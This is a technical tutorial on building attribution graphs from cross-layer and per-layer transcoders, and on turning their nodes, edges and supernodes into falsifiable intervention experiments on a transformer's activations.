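# Testing predictions from attribution graphs against a transformer's activations

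## What an attribution graph says about a model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led a language model to its next word on one prompt. The nodes represent pieces of the prompt, internal features that were active while the model processed it, and candidate outputs. Each arrow has a number that measures how much one node raised or lowered another's value. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the graphs in this form at Anthropic, and several other groups have since built their own versions.

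Researchers compute an attribution graph on a substitute for the model, built for a single prompt out of parts that people can interpret. Every node and arrow is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, called the underlying model. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by reading the underlying model's activations (the numbers and vectors it computes internally while processing an input) or by changing them and observing the effects. How the substitute differs from the underlying model determines what those tests have to establish.

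### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and maps each token to a vector called its embedding. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the layer as two additions:

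x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The whole method depends on the residual stream being a sum. Each part only adds to the stream, so at any point it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers added.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head does two things. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position draws on itself and on earlier positions. It also applies a fixed linear transformation, the OV matrix, to the information it draws. The attention pattern depends nonlinearly on the input, but for a given pattern, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

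The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original number of dimensions. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Before attention or an MLP reads the residual stream, a normalization step divides the vector by a measure of its magnitude, which is also nonlinear.

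After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers read and change a model's activations with hooks. A hook is code attached to a point in the forward pass, the single run from tokens to logits, that records or replaces the activation there. Recording an activation doesn't affect the run, but replacing it changes everything the model then computes from it, so researchers can run experiments as well as take measurements. Most people don't write hooks from scratch. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for computing attribution graphs. Its central object is by default a subclass of the "hooked transformer" in TransformerLens, an older interpretability library, so anyone who has loaded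 a model to draw a graph can intervene on the same object.

### Features in place of neurons

Neurons make poor nodes for an attribution graph, even though they are the model's actual components. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it fires for several unrelated concepts, so its activity alone doesn't identify which concept is present. The usual explanation is that models have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Hanna and colleagues also point out that neuron activations are seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is actively firing.

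One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few "features", each ideally tied to one concept. These features are good units for describing a vector, but they don't describe how the model computed it. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the strength of this connection therefore changes from input to input.

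Their alternative is the transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It replaces the computation, where the autoencoder only re-describes a result. With x for the MLP's input, a transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a very long list of feature activations, nearly all zero on any given token. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what the feature responds to. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the residual stream when active. Training penalizes error in the predicted output and also penalizes feature activity, which keeps most activations at zero.

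A transcoder of this kind writes only to the output of its own layer, hence "per-layer transcoder", or PLT. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. Let x^ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ^ℓ the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. Then

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

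ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

The first line is the encoder, which computes each feature's preactivation as the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. JumpReLU sets preactivations below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The second line is the decoder, in which every layer up to ℓ contributes to the reconstruction. A single CLT feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical PLT features in successive layers.

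The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger production model, a CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%. The part that a CLT fails to reconstruct remains in the graph.

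People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens that its decoder vector promotes. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of a small model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the researchers themselves judged what counted as a clear pattern. A node's label is a human guess about what a vector represents, so it can be wrong even when every number in the graph is right.

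### Building the local replacement model

With a CLT in hand, one could simply take out the MLPs and run the model on the CLT's reconstructions. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It drifts, because each layer's error feeds into the next layer's input and the errors compound. To explain what the underlying model did on a specific prompt they need something that stays closer to it, so they build a local replacement model, for that prompt only. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, spell out the construction for per-layer transcoders, and it goes the same way for a CLT:

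1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the output of every MLP.
2. Put the transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
3. At every layer and token position, take the difference between the recorded MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add it back as a constant.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their recorded values.

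Step 3 corrects the drift. The constant adds back whatever the transcoder missed, so every layer receives exactly the input it received in the original run.

Step 4 freezes the attention patterns so that each head becomes a linear map. The heads still move information between token positions through their OV matrices, but with fixed weights. The result is, in effect, one very large network of features spanning all token positions, in which the only nonlinearity is the threshold on each feature. Because the patterns are fixed, the graph cannot explain why the model attended where it did.

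The constants in steps 3 and 4 apply to only one prompt, and changing a word makes them all out of date. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe these graphs as execution traces in their write-up of a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

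### Nodes, edges and supernodes

The attribution graph is a record of who contributed what to whom in the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- An embedding node for each token of the prompt.
- A feature node for each active feature at each token position. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes.
- An error node for the constant that step 3 added at a given layer and position. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.
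- A logit node for each likely next token. The circuit-tracer library takes the ten most likely tokens, or as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability if that is fewer.

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and its weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two features in the local replacement model. To get w(s→t), take the vector that the source's decoder writes at each layer from its own up to the one before the target, carry each vector forward to the target's layer and position, take the dot product with the target's encoder vector, and add up the results. "Carrying forward" means multiplying by a fixed matrix that sums over every available route. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector as it is. A step through an attention head multiplies it by the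 frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Embedding and error nodes have no activation and decoder of their own, so the embedding or error vector itself goes into the formula in their place. Put differently, w(s→t) is the slope of the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation when all the frozen parts stay frozen.

Edge weights have a sign. A positive edge means that the source raised the target's preactivation, a negative edge that it lowered it.

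The preactivation of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. It is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, which is the sum of what earlier nodes wrote. The frozen model carries each of these contributions forward linearly, so the dot product splits exactly into one term for each upstream node, and those terms are the edges. Take a feature with three inputs and some invented numbers. One source has activation 4 and weight 0.5, which gives an edge of +2. A second has activation 3 and weight −0.2, which gives an edge of −0.6. An error node contributes +0.3. The preactivation is 1.7, and if the threshold is 1, the feature fires at 1.7. (Transcoders with bias terms add a constant to this sum.) *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on the same identity for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that takes images as well as text.

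The linearity also reduces the computation needed to build the graph. One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, whereas older methods had to knock out features one at a time or rely on gradient estimates. These edges are exact only for the local replacement model, and each covers only a direct effect. If feature A excites B and B excites C, the graph has edges from A to B and from B to C, but it may have none from A to C. The effect of A on C is then indirect, meaning that it passes through at least one feature in between.

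For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG)". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have positive edges to features that promote outputting the first letter of that word. These have positive edges to features that promote "DAG", which feed the logit. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym. The word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, presumably because it contributes mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

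Three separate features fire on the word "Digital", each in different cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter on this prompt, where the only relevant fact about the word is that it begins with D. All three features also have positive edges to the same targets. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit, a supernode, meaning a group of features that play the same role on the prompt. They want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign.

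The boxes in published diagrams are almost always supernodes, which are groups of features that people chose. The team tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. A year later, *ADAG* (2026) still describes the grouping in earlier work as largely manual. It also criticizes grouping features by the texts on which they fire and the output tokens they directly promote. Both kinds of evidence describe a feature at the token where it is active, but a feature may matter mainly for its effect on much later tokens. A supernode therefore adds the hypothesis that its members belong together to the hypotheses in the edges.

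### Influence, pruning and two scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Finding the part worth looking at requires a measure of each node's influence, which is how much the node matters to the output through all paths, including those with many steps.

The calculation starts from the table of edge weights. Replace every weight by its absolute value, then scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (The literature uses the letter A for this matrix and for the edge weights both. Here A with an arrow is a signed edge weight, and A alone is the unsigned, normalized matrix.) The entries of A are the strengths of one-step paths. The entries of A² are the strengths of two-step paths, summed over all the nodes in between, and so on. Total influence is the sum over paths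 of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the influence of one node on another. To get a node's influence on the output, take its entries in the rows of B that belong to the logit nodes and average them, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens.

In a small made-up graph, a token feeds a feature with weight +3, and an error node feeds the same feature with weight −1. The only logit receives +2 from the feature and +2 directly from the token. After normalization, which uses the weights' absolute values, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the error node, and the logit gets 0.5 from each of its two sources. The token's influence on the logit is 0.5 by the direct path plus 0.5 × 0.75 through the feature, or 0.875 in total. The error node's influence is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which doesn't show that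 the error node pushes the feature down. Influence ranks nodes by importance but doesn't give the direction of their effects, so predicting whether an output will rise or fall requires the signed edges.

Pruning uses influence to cut the graph to a readable size. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. It then does the same for the edges among the survivors, with a threshold of about 98% in the original work. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 80% and 95%. With their default settings Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 of the edges. They admit that the thresholds are arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and ending up with something a person can read. The choice matters a good deal, as their figures for a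 single acronym prompt illustrate:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score in the last column is one of two measures of how much of the computation the features capture, as opposed to the error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from feature or embedding nodes instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the logit. The replacement score is the fraction of the paths from embeddings to logits, weighted by strength, that run only through features. Nodes removed by pruning count as errors, so completeness falls from row to row in the table.

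In the toy graph, the replacement score is 0.875, the token's share of everything that reaches the logit. Completeness is about 0.92, because the logit, with weight 1, gets all of its input from non-error nodes, and the feature, with weight 0.5, gets three quarters of its input from them. Completeness is the more lenient score because it counts each step that features explain, even if the path behind that step begins at an error node.

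On real graphs the two can come apart badly. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for two dictionaries of 10 million features each:

| Transcoder type | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer (CLT) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer (PLT) | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The PLT explains each step of the computation almost as well as the CLT, but it does much worse from end to end, probably mostly because its paths are longer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from embedding to logit took 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph, since the PLT needs several features in a row to pass along what a CLT feature writes to many layers at once. If each step keeps 0.80 of a path's strength in the CLT graph and 0.78 in the PLT graph, with the rest lost to error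 nodes, then roughly 0.60 survives 2.3 steps and 0.40 survives 3.7. These figures are close to the reported scores, but the estimate is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt and the loss is surely not uniform.

CLTs also did better in the joint replication, where Lindsey and colleagues trained a range of transcoders on GPT-2, a small older model. The CLTs generally got higher replacement scores than PLTs with roughly the same number of parameters, though the researchers did not think the PLTs were dramatically worse. The comparison matters in practice because PLTs take less compute to train and many published graphs use them.

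### A match that proves nothing

A high score means that the graph's explanation has few gaps. But both scores come from the graph's own edge weights, not from experiments on the underlying model, so an explanation can be complete and still be wrong.

The local replacement model always reproduces the underlying model's outputs exactly on its prompt, because error terms make up any difference between the transcoder's reconstructions and the true MLP outputs. This match is therefore no evidence that the graph describes how the model works. A transcoder with random weights would reconstruct the MLP outputs badly, but with large error terms added, the final logits would still match the original's. The graph would have many feature nodes and arrows, and the arrows would add up correctly at every node, but none of it would have anything to do with how the model works. The graph's scores would at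 least reveal this problem, since so much of the influence would come from error nodes. They would not reveal it if the transcoder reconstructed the activations well but computed them differently from the model.

A more informative comparison leaves out the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues ran the plain replacement model, with no corrections and with attention free to change. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the underlying model's most likely next token on about 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts on which the underlying model predicts the correct next token with less than 80% confidence, so that trivial continuations would not inflate the figure. On roughly the other half of the prompts, the features alone produce a different token, and the corrections are needed to recover the underlying model's choice.

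Even in the half of cases where the replacement model predicts the same token as the original, the two may reach it by different means. Lindsey and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-2, where further training on the final output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not improve the graphs' replacement scores.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away. Here that point is the unmodified prompt, where the match is uninformative. Testing the graph requires changing an activation in the underlying model and checking whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts. The researchers use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the replacement and underlying models respond alike. They could not guarantee it by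 training, so they had to check for it afterwards.

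## Turning nodes and edges into predictions that can fail

People often summarize an attribution graph in a sentence such as "the model works out the state before it names the capital", which can't be tested as it stands because it doesn't specify which activation to change or what should happen afterwards. The graph's labels, edges, paths and layers are more specific, and each implies something about activations that a researcher can check. Some of these implications could easily turn out false, but others are poor tests because they are almost certain to come true whatever the model does.

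### Labels

A label is a claim about when a feature fires. If a feature detects the word "Texas", it should fire on that token, but not on the neighbouring tokens, in sentences that nobody looked at when choosing the label. Usually more than one label fits the texts seen so far, so the informative inputs are those for which the candidate labels imply different activations.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature peaked on "is" with an activation of 3.6, so it could have been a detector for the verb. A verb detector should also fire on the "is" of "A state in the United States is Texas", but this feature didn't. It did fire on the "is" of "The capital city of Texas is Austin", at 26.3, and it fired most strongly,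 at 62.9, on the "the" just before "capital city" in a longer sentence. Birardi and Paulo labelled the feature Say "capital" and describe it as firing immediately before the word "capital". That description doesn't quite fit, since "Austin" comes next in one of these sentences and the feature also fired before "seat of government". "About to mention a capital" seems a better label, and sentences about Paris or Tokyo would test it.

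Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake with arithmetic. Working from sample texts alone, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature should be active on 36 + 59 under either label, but on 37 + 58 only under the wrong one.

Sometimes the graph itself rules a label out. Suppose that a feature gets its input directly from features for the two numbers in a sum. Its preactivation is then one term for the first number plus one term for the second, f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y), and it follows that

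f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must be above it too. A feature that fires on 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 therefore also fires on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Because of it, no feature with only these direct inputs can fire on all sums ending in 5 and no others, even if its sample texts suggest that it does.

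A label of the form "say X" also implies an effect on the output, so testing it fully requires intervening to strengthen the feature and checking that the logit of X rises. A researcher can also replace a label with an explicit rule, which leaves less room for a generous reading. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature for a word only if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either it promoted the word (or its beginning) or the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most.

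### Edges

The sign of an edge predicts whether suppressing its source will lower or raise its target. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Suppressing those features should lower the "basketball" logit and raise the "football" logit. The prediction has to be about logits because probabilities add up to 1, so "football" would tend to become more probable whenever "basketball" became less probable, even without a negative edge.

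Testing an edge from one feature to another is a weaker test than it looks. Suppose feature A has a positive edge to feature B. Suppressing A removes what its decoder writes to the residual stream. If the attention patterns are frozen, that change reaches B through fixed linear weights, so B falls by an amount that a researcher could calculate in advance from those weights. Ameisen and colleagues describe such direct effects as nearly forced, and guaranteed when the intervention ends at the layer where B reads.

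A prediction about an indirect effect through B can fail in a way that a prediction about a direct edge can't. B exists only in the transcoder, which imitates the output of an MLP in the underlying model. B's activation can fall exactly as computed while the MLP's output hardly changes, and then the features that B supposedly drives won't respond.

### A chain with numbers

Take a chain in which A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes an output token. All the numbers are invented.

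- A's edge to B is 3.0, and B's other inputs add up to 1.0, so B has an activation of 4.0.
- B's weight onto C is 0.5, which makes the edge 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. C's other inputs add up to 1.5, so C has an activation of 3.5.
- C's weight onto the logit is 0.4.
- Every feature has an activation threshold of 0.5.

Let m be the steering factor, the number that multiplies A's activation in the intervention. With J for JumpReLU, the threshold function, the graph predicts

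B = J(1.0 + 3.0m)

C = J(1.5 + 0.5B)

change in logit = 0.4(C − 3.5)

The last column of the table shows what one would get by ignoring the thresholds and extending the straight line.

| Steering factor | B | C | Change in logit | Linear extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 1 (no change) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
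| −5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −3.6 |

At a factor of 0, B loses the 3.0 that came from A and keeps 1.0, which is still above the threshold, so the loss passes down the chain in proportion. At a factor of −1, B's preactivation is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, so B switches off. C then loses the full 2.0 it got from B, but it can't lose more than that, and its other inputs keep it at 1.5.

B switches off when 1.0 + 3.0m drops below 0.5, which happens at a factor m of about −0.17. Below that point, the graph predicts that suppressing A more strongly will have no further effect through this chain. If the logit keeps falling as m goes from −1 to −5, the effect must be coming through some other route.

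A large factor can be reasonable. In their acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues found that inhibiting a supernode that contains a single feature had only a minor effect on the logit at −1 but a visible one at −5. The toy chain behaves similarly if A's edge to B is 0.3 instead of 3.0. B then starts at 1.3, is still on at −1 with an activation of 0.7, and is off at −5. The sensible factor depends on the edge, but trying both −1 and −5 and reporting the better result makes the test easier to pass.

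These figures describe the local replacement model, and the underlying model will not match them exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the two models responded to the same disturbances. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. They suspect that the predicted sizes are inaccurate partly because the local replacement model keeps its normalization denominators fixed. The predicted sign of a distant effect is therefore more trustworthy than its predicted size.

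### Influence ranks effects without giving their direction

Influence, which ignores signs, gives a quick estimate of how much A matters to C. B gets 3.0 of its 4.0 units of input from A, and C gets 2.0 of its 3.5 units from B. If all the other inputs are positive, A's influence on C is 0.75 × 0.57, or about 0.43. Setting A to zero lowers C from 3.5 to 2.0, also a drop of about 43%. The two figures match exactly only because every input is positive and no feature crosses its threshold.

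Suppose the inputs to B are different: A still contributes +3.0, but a new feature D contributes −3.0 and the rest add up to +4.0. B is still 4.0 and C is still 3.5. In absolute terms, B receives 10.0 units, of which A and D supply 3.0 each, so each has an influence on C of 0.3 × 0.57, or about 0.17. Although their influence is identical, their effects are opposite: removing A lowers C to 2.0, and removing D raises it to 5.0.

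The product of the signs along a path gives the direction of the effect. Both edges on the path from A to C are positive, so removing A lowers C. The path from D to C has one negative edge, so removing D raises C. When several paths connect the same two nodes, the total effect is the sum of their signed strengths, and a strong positive path may nearly cancel a strong negative one. In that case, influence would be high but the actual effect would be small.

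Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence ranks the effects of ablation by size. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much later features changed relative to their original activations. Influence and the size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean identical rankings). Because they took the absolute value of each change, the result only supports using influence to predict which effects will be large, not whether they will be increases or decreases.

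### Parallel paths

When two paths lead to the same output, the graph predicts that suppressing one will leave the other intact. In the Michael Jordan example, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from the name to basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the logit and a smaller effect on the other group.

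A prediction that something will stay the same is especially useful because a crude intervention can't easily satisfy it. Enough damage to the residual stream will lower almost any feature, and it would have lowered the "sport" features too. But a "comparatively smaller" change is not zero, so the prediction should specify how much the other path may change.

Parallel paths also limit how big an effect to expect. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B reaches "Austin" from "Dallas" partly through "Texas" features and partly through shortcuts that skip them. The graph therefore predicts that suppressing "Texas" will weaken "Austin", perhaps without changing the model's answer. If the model still answers "Austin", the path through "Texas" may still be real, because the shortcuts can also produce that answer.

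### Substitutions with a named answer

Grouping features into a supernode amounts to claiming that they share a role. If they do, replacing them with a group that fills the same role on another prompt should change the model's answer to one the researcher can predict. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports several such substitutions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the best known, replacing "Texas" features with "California" features makes the model answer Sacramento instead of Austin.

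In a less obvious case, the model predicts 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6, and the year before the journal's founding, 1959, ends in 9. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is active, and it leads to an answer ending in 5. If that is its role, replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 should produce an answer ending in 8. Lindsey and colleagues made this substitution, and the model predicted 1998.

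In prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they also replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They injected the synonym features at six times their natural activation, though the answer flipped at about four times. The result shows that these features can make the model give a synonym, but it's less clear that they work the same way at normal strength.

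A much larger experiment by Birardi and Paulo illustrates why a prediction should name the new answer. They took prompts about the capitals of all 50 US states and, for each of 2,450 ordered pairs of states, suppressed the features of one state and amplified those of the other. The continuation contained the beginning of the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer, and 4.2% for features chosen only for their high influence. Yet in three of the four subject areas they tested, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, so a prediction that the original answer would merely weaken could have been confirmed with features picked at random.

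The 72.8% is a best case because it counts the most successful of seven feature combinations for each pair, including successes found by searching over strengths when the default failed. The controls also had a search. For prompts asking for painters' first names, the rate was only 18.9%.

### Layers and positions

Every feature reads at a particular layer, so a graph also predicts where in the network an intervention will stop working. Suppose the chain uses per-layer transcoders, with A in layer 10, B in layer 20 and C in layer 30. The researcher suppresses A with constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs over a range of layers at precomputed values, so no feature inside the range can pass on its response to the suppression.

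If the range ends at layer 19, B and C can respond and the logit falls by 0.6. If it extends to layer 20, the MLP output that carries B's contribution can no longer change, so C stays at 3.5 and the chain's effect on the logit should disappear. If the effect disappears at layer 14 instead, something in layer 14 is producing the effect that the graph attributes to B. Ameisen and colleagues applied this reasoning to their acronym prompt, where the features for one word act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. They expected the effect on the logit to level off before layer 13 and shrink from there on.

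A node's token position also gives a testable prediction about where an intervention should work. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" are active on the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and another candidate rhyme, "habit", and injected "green", one token position at a time. The intervention changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break.

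### From "the model plans" to something testable

The couplet result is evidence that the model plans its rhymes, but "plans" is vague. Some earlier researchers counted a model as planning if they could decode a future word from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that one could also decode the future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which has no need to plan. They set two conditions instead. An internal representation of the planned word must cause the model to produce that word later, and it must also cause the model to produce a context that suits the word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of "Austin" might satisfy the first condition but probably fails the second, because the model can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next.

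Both conditions are causal, so they lead to experiments. Hanna and Ameisen used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after that is "accountant". In the graph for Qwen-3 14B, an open model, features for "accountant" feed features that promote the word itself, and these feed features that promote "an". Three predictions follow:

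- On prompts that the model gets right, setting the planning features to zero should make the correct article less likely.
- On prompts that it gets wrong, multiplying them by five should make the correct article more likely.
- If the effect runs through the intermediate features, then freezing all the other features should weaken it.

All three predictions held where the correct article was "an". Multiplying the planning features by five with the other features frozen hurt as often as it helped, so a direct effect of "accountant" on "an" can't explain the result. Where the correct article was "a", the first two interventions changed almost nothing, presumably because "a" is more common and the model chooses it by default. A prediction about "the correct article" would have averaged these cases together and looked half right for no obvious reason.

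*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits the claim about rhymes into three predictions that the original couplet experiment had combined. It tests them across seven combinations of small open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters), transcoders and rhymes.

| Prediction | Result that counts against it | What Jacopin found |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works at one token position only | It works at several positions, or at none | One position in all seven combinations |
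| That position is the line break before the rhyming line | It works next to the rhyming word instead | The last token of the prompt in six combinations, one token earlier in the seventh |
| Features for the planned word are active at the line break | They are no more common there than in the middle of a line | No more common in any combination |

The first prediction alone is compatible with improvisation, since steering just before the rhyming word can change that word without any plan. An earlier paper by Jacopin reported position-specific steering as a replication of the result on Claude, even though the effective position was the last token. Separating the predictions exposed this mistake. The effective position was also partly generic, because random features had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt too, although that effect was far smaller.

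The study also shows why a prediction should specify the size of the expected effect. In one combination, steering made the target word 157 times more likely, but this raised its probability to only 0.0000045. Jacopin therefore sorts effects by absolute probability and calls an effect behavioural only if the target word's probability reaches at least 0.1. Two of the seven combinations meet this threshold.

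These results do not refute planning in Claude, and Jacopin does not claim that they do. The models tested are far smaller, and without attribution graphs for their transcoders, Jacopin had to pick features by the words their decoder vectors promote. This search could miss a plan held in other features. A negative result counts against a prediction only if the experiment could have found the effect, so the prediction should include that requirement.

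### Writing the prediction down

The short table below gives an example of a complete prediction. It treats the A-B-C chain as if it were the chain from "accountant" to "an", and uses the invented activations and layers from above.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | For sign and size: "Someone who handles financial records is". For sign only: 30 other prompts where the answer starts with a vowel sound, with planning features chosen by a fixed rule |
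| Feature | A, the "accountant" supernode, with a list of its members |
| Position | The last token, "is" |
| Layer | Patching from layer 10 to layer 19, just before B reads |
| Intervention | Steering factor 0, attention patterns frozen |
| Expected sign and size | C, the "say 'an'" feature, falls from 3.5 to about 2.0. The logit for "an" falls by about 0.6 |
| What must not change | Features that register the need for some article, and the logit for "a" |
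| Refuted if | C or the logit for "an" stays put or rises, or the logit for "a" falls as much as the logit for "an" |

The graph describes one prompt, so the sizes apply only to that prompt. For the other 30 prompts, the graph supports at most a prediction about direction. Predicting sizes for them requires computing 30 more graphs.

The researcher has to fill in every row before measuring anything, and published work often leaves some rows open. For each supernode in the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect on the logit, and they describe their choice of steering factors as somewhat ad hoc. This is reasonable for exploration, but the reported effect is then the largest of many attempts, and a prediction that lets the layer and the strength vary is much harder to refute. Searching for a good strength can still be necessary.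 In Birardi and Paulo's experiment, most of the successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the default of 20. The researcher can search on separate prompts and then fix the chosen strength for the actual test.

Researchers also need to settle labels and groupings before they measure the effects of any intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Otherwise they could easily look at the results, remove the unresponsive features from a supernode, and report that the supernode responded as predicted.

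B's fall from 4.0 to 1.0 is not in the table. The fall follows from the weights, because the attention patterns are frozen and the patching range ends just before B reads. It is still worth measuring, because if B stays at 4.0, the intervention code most likely has a bug.

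## Testing predictions by reading activations on new inputs

A researcher can test many predictions from an attribution graph without changing the model. If the graph contains a feature labelled "Texas", the researcher writes new sentences, runs the underlying model on them, and checks whether the feature fires where the label implies it should. The test takes one forward pass per sentence and catches many wrong labels. It can't show that the feature affects the model's output, so it works best as a first check before an intervention.

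### Choosing the inputs

"Texas" could mean at least three things. The feature might detect the word, it might represent the state however the text refers to it, or it might fire on the name of any US state. The three labels agree on many sentences about Texas, but not on every input:

| Input | The word "Texas" | The state of Texas | Any state's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She moved to Texas in 2010" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
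| "She was born in Houston" | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| "She moved to Ohio in 2010" | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| "She was born in Madrid" | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the labels. The inputs in the other rows are still worth running, because if the feature fires on the Madrid sentence, none of the labels fits.

The prediction should specify the token on which the feature will fire. In a language model, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. In the second sentence, a feature for the state can fire on "Houston" or later, but not on "born".

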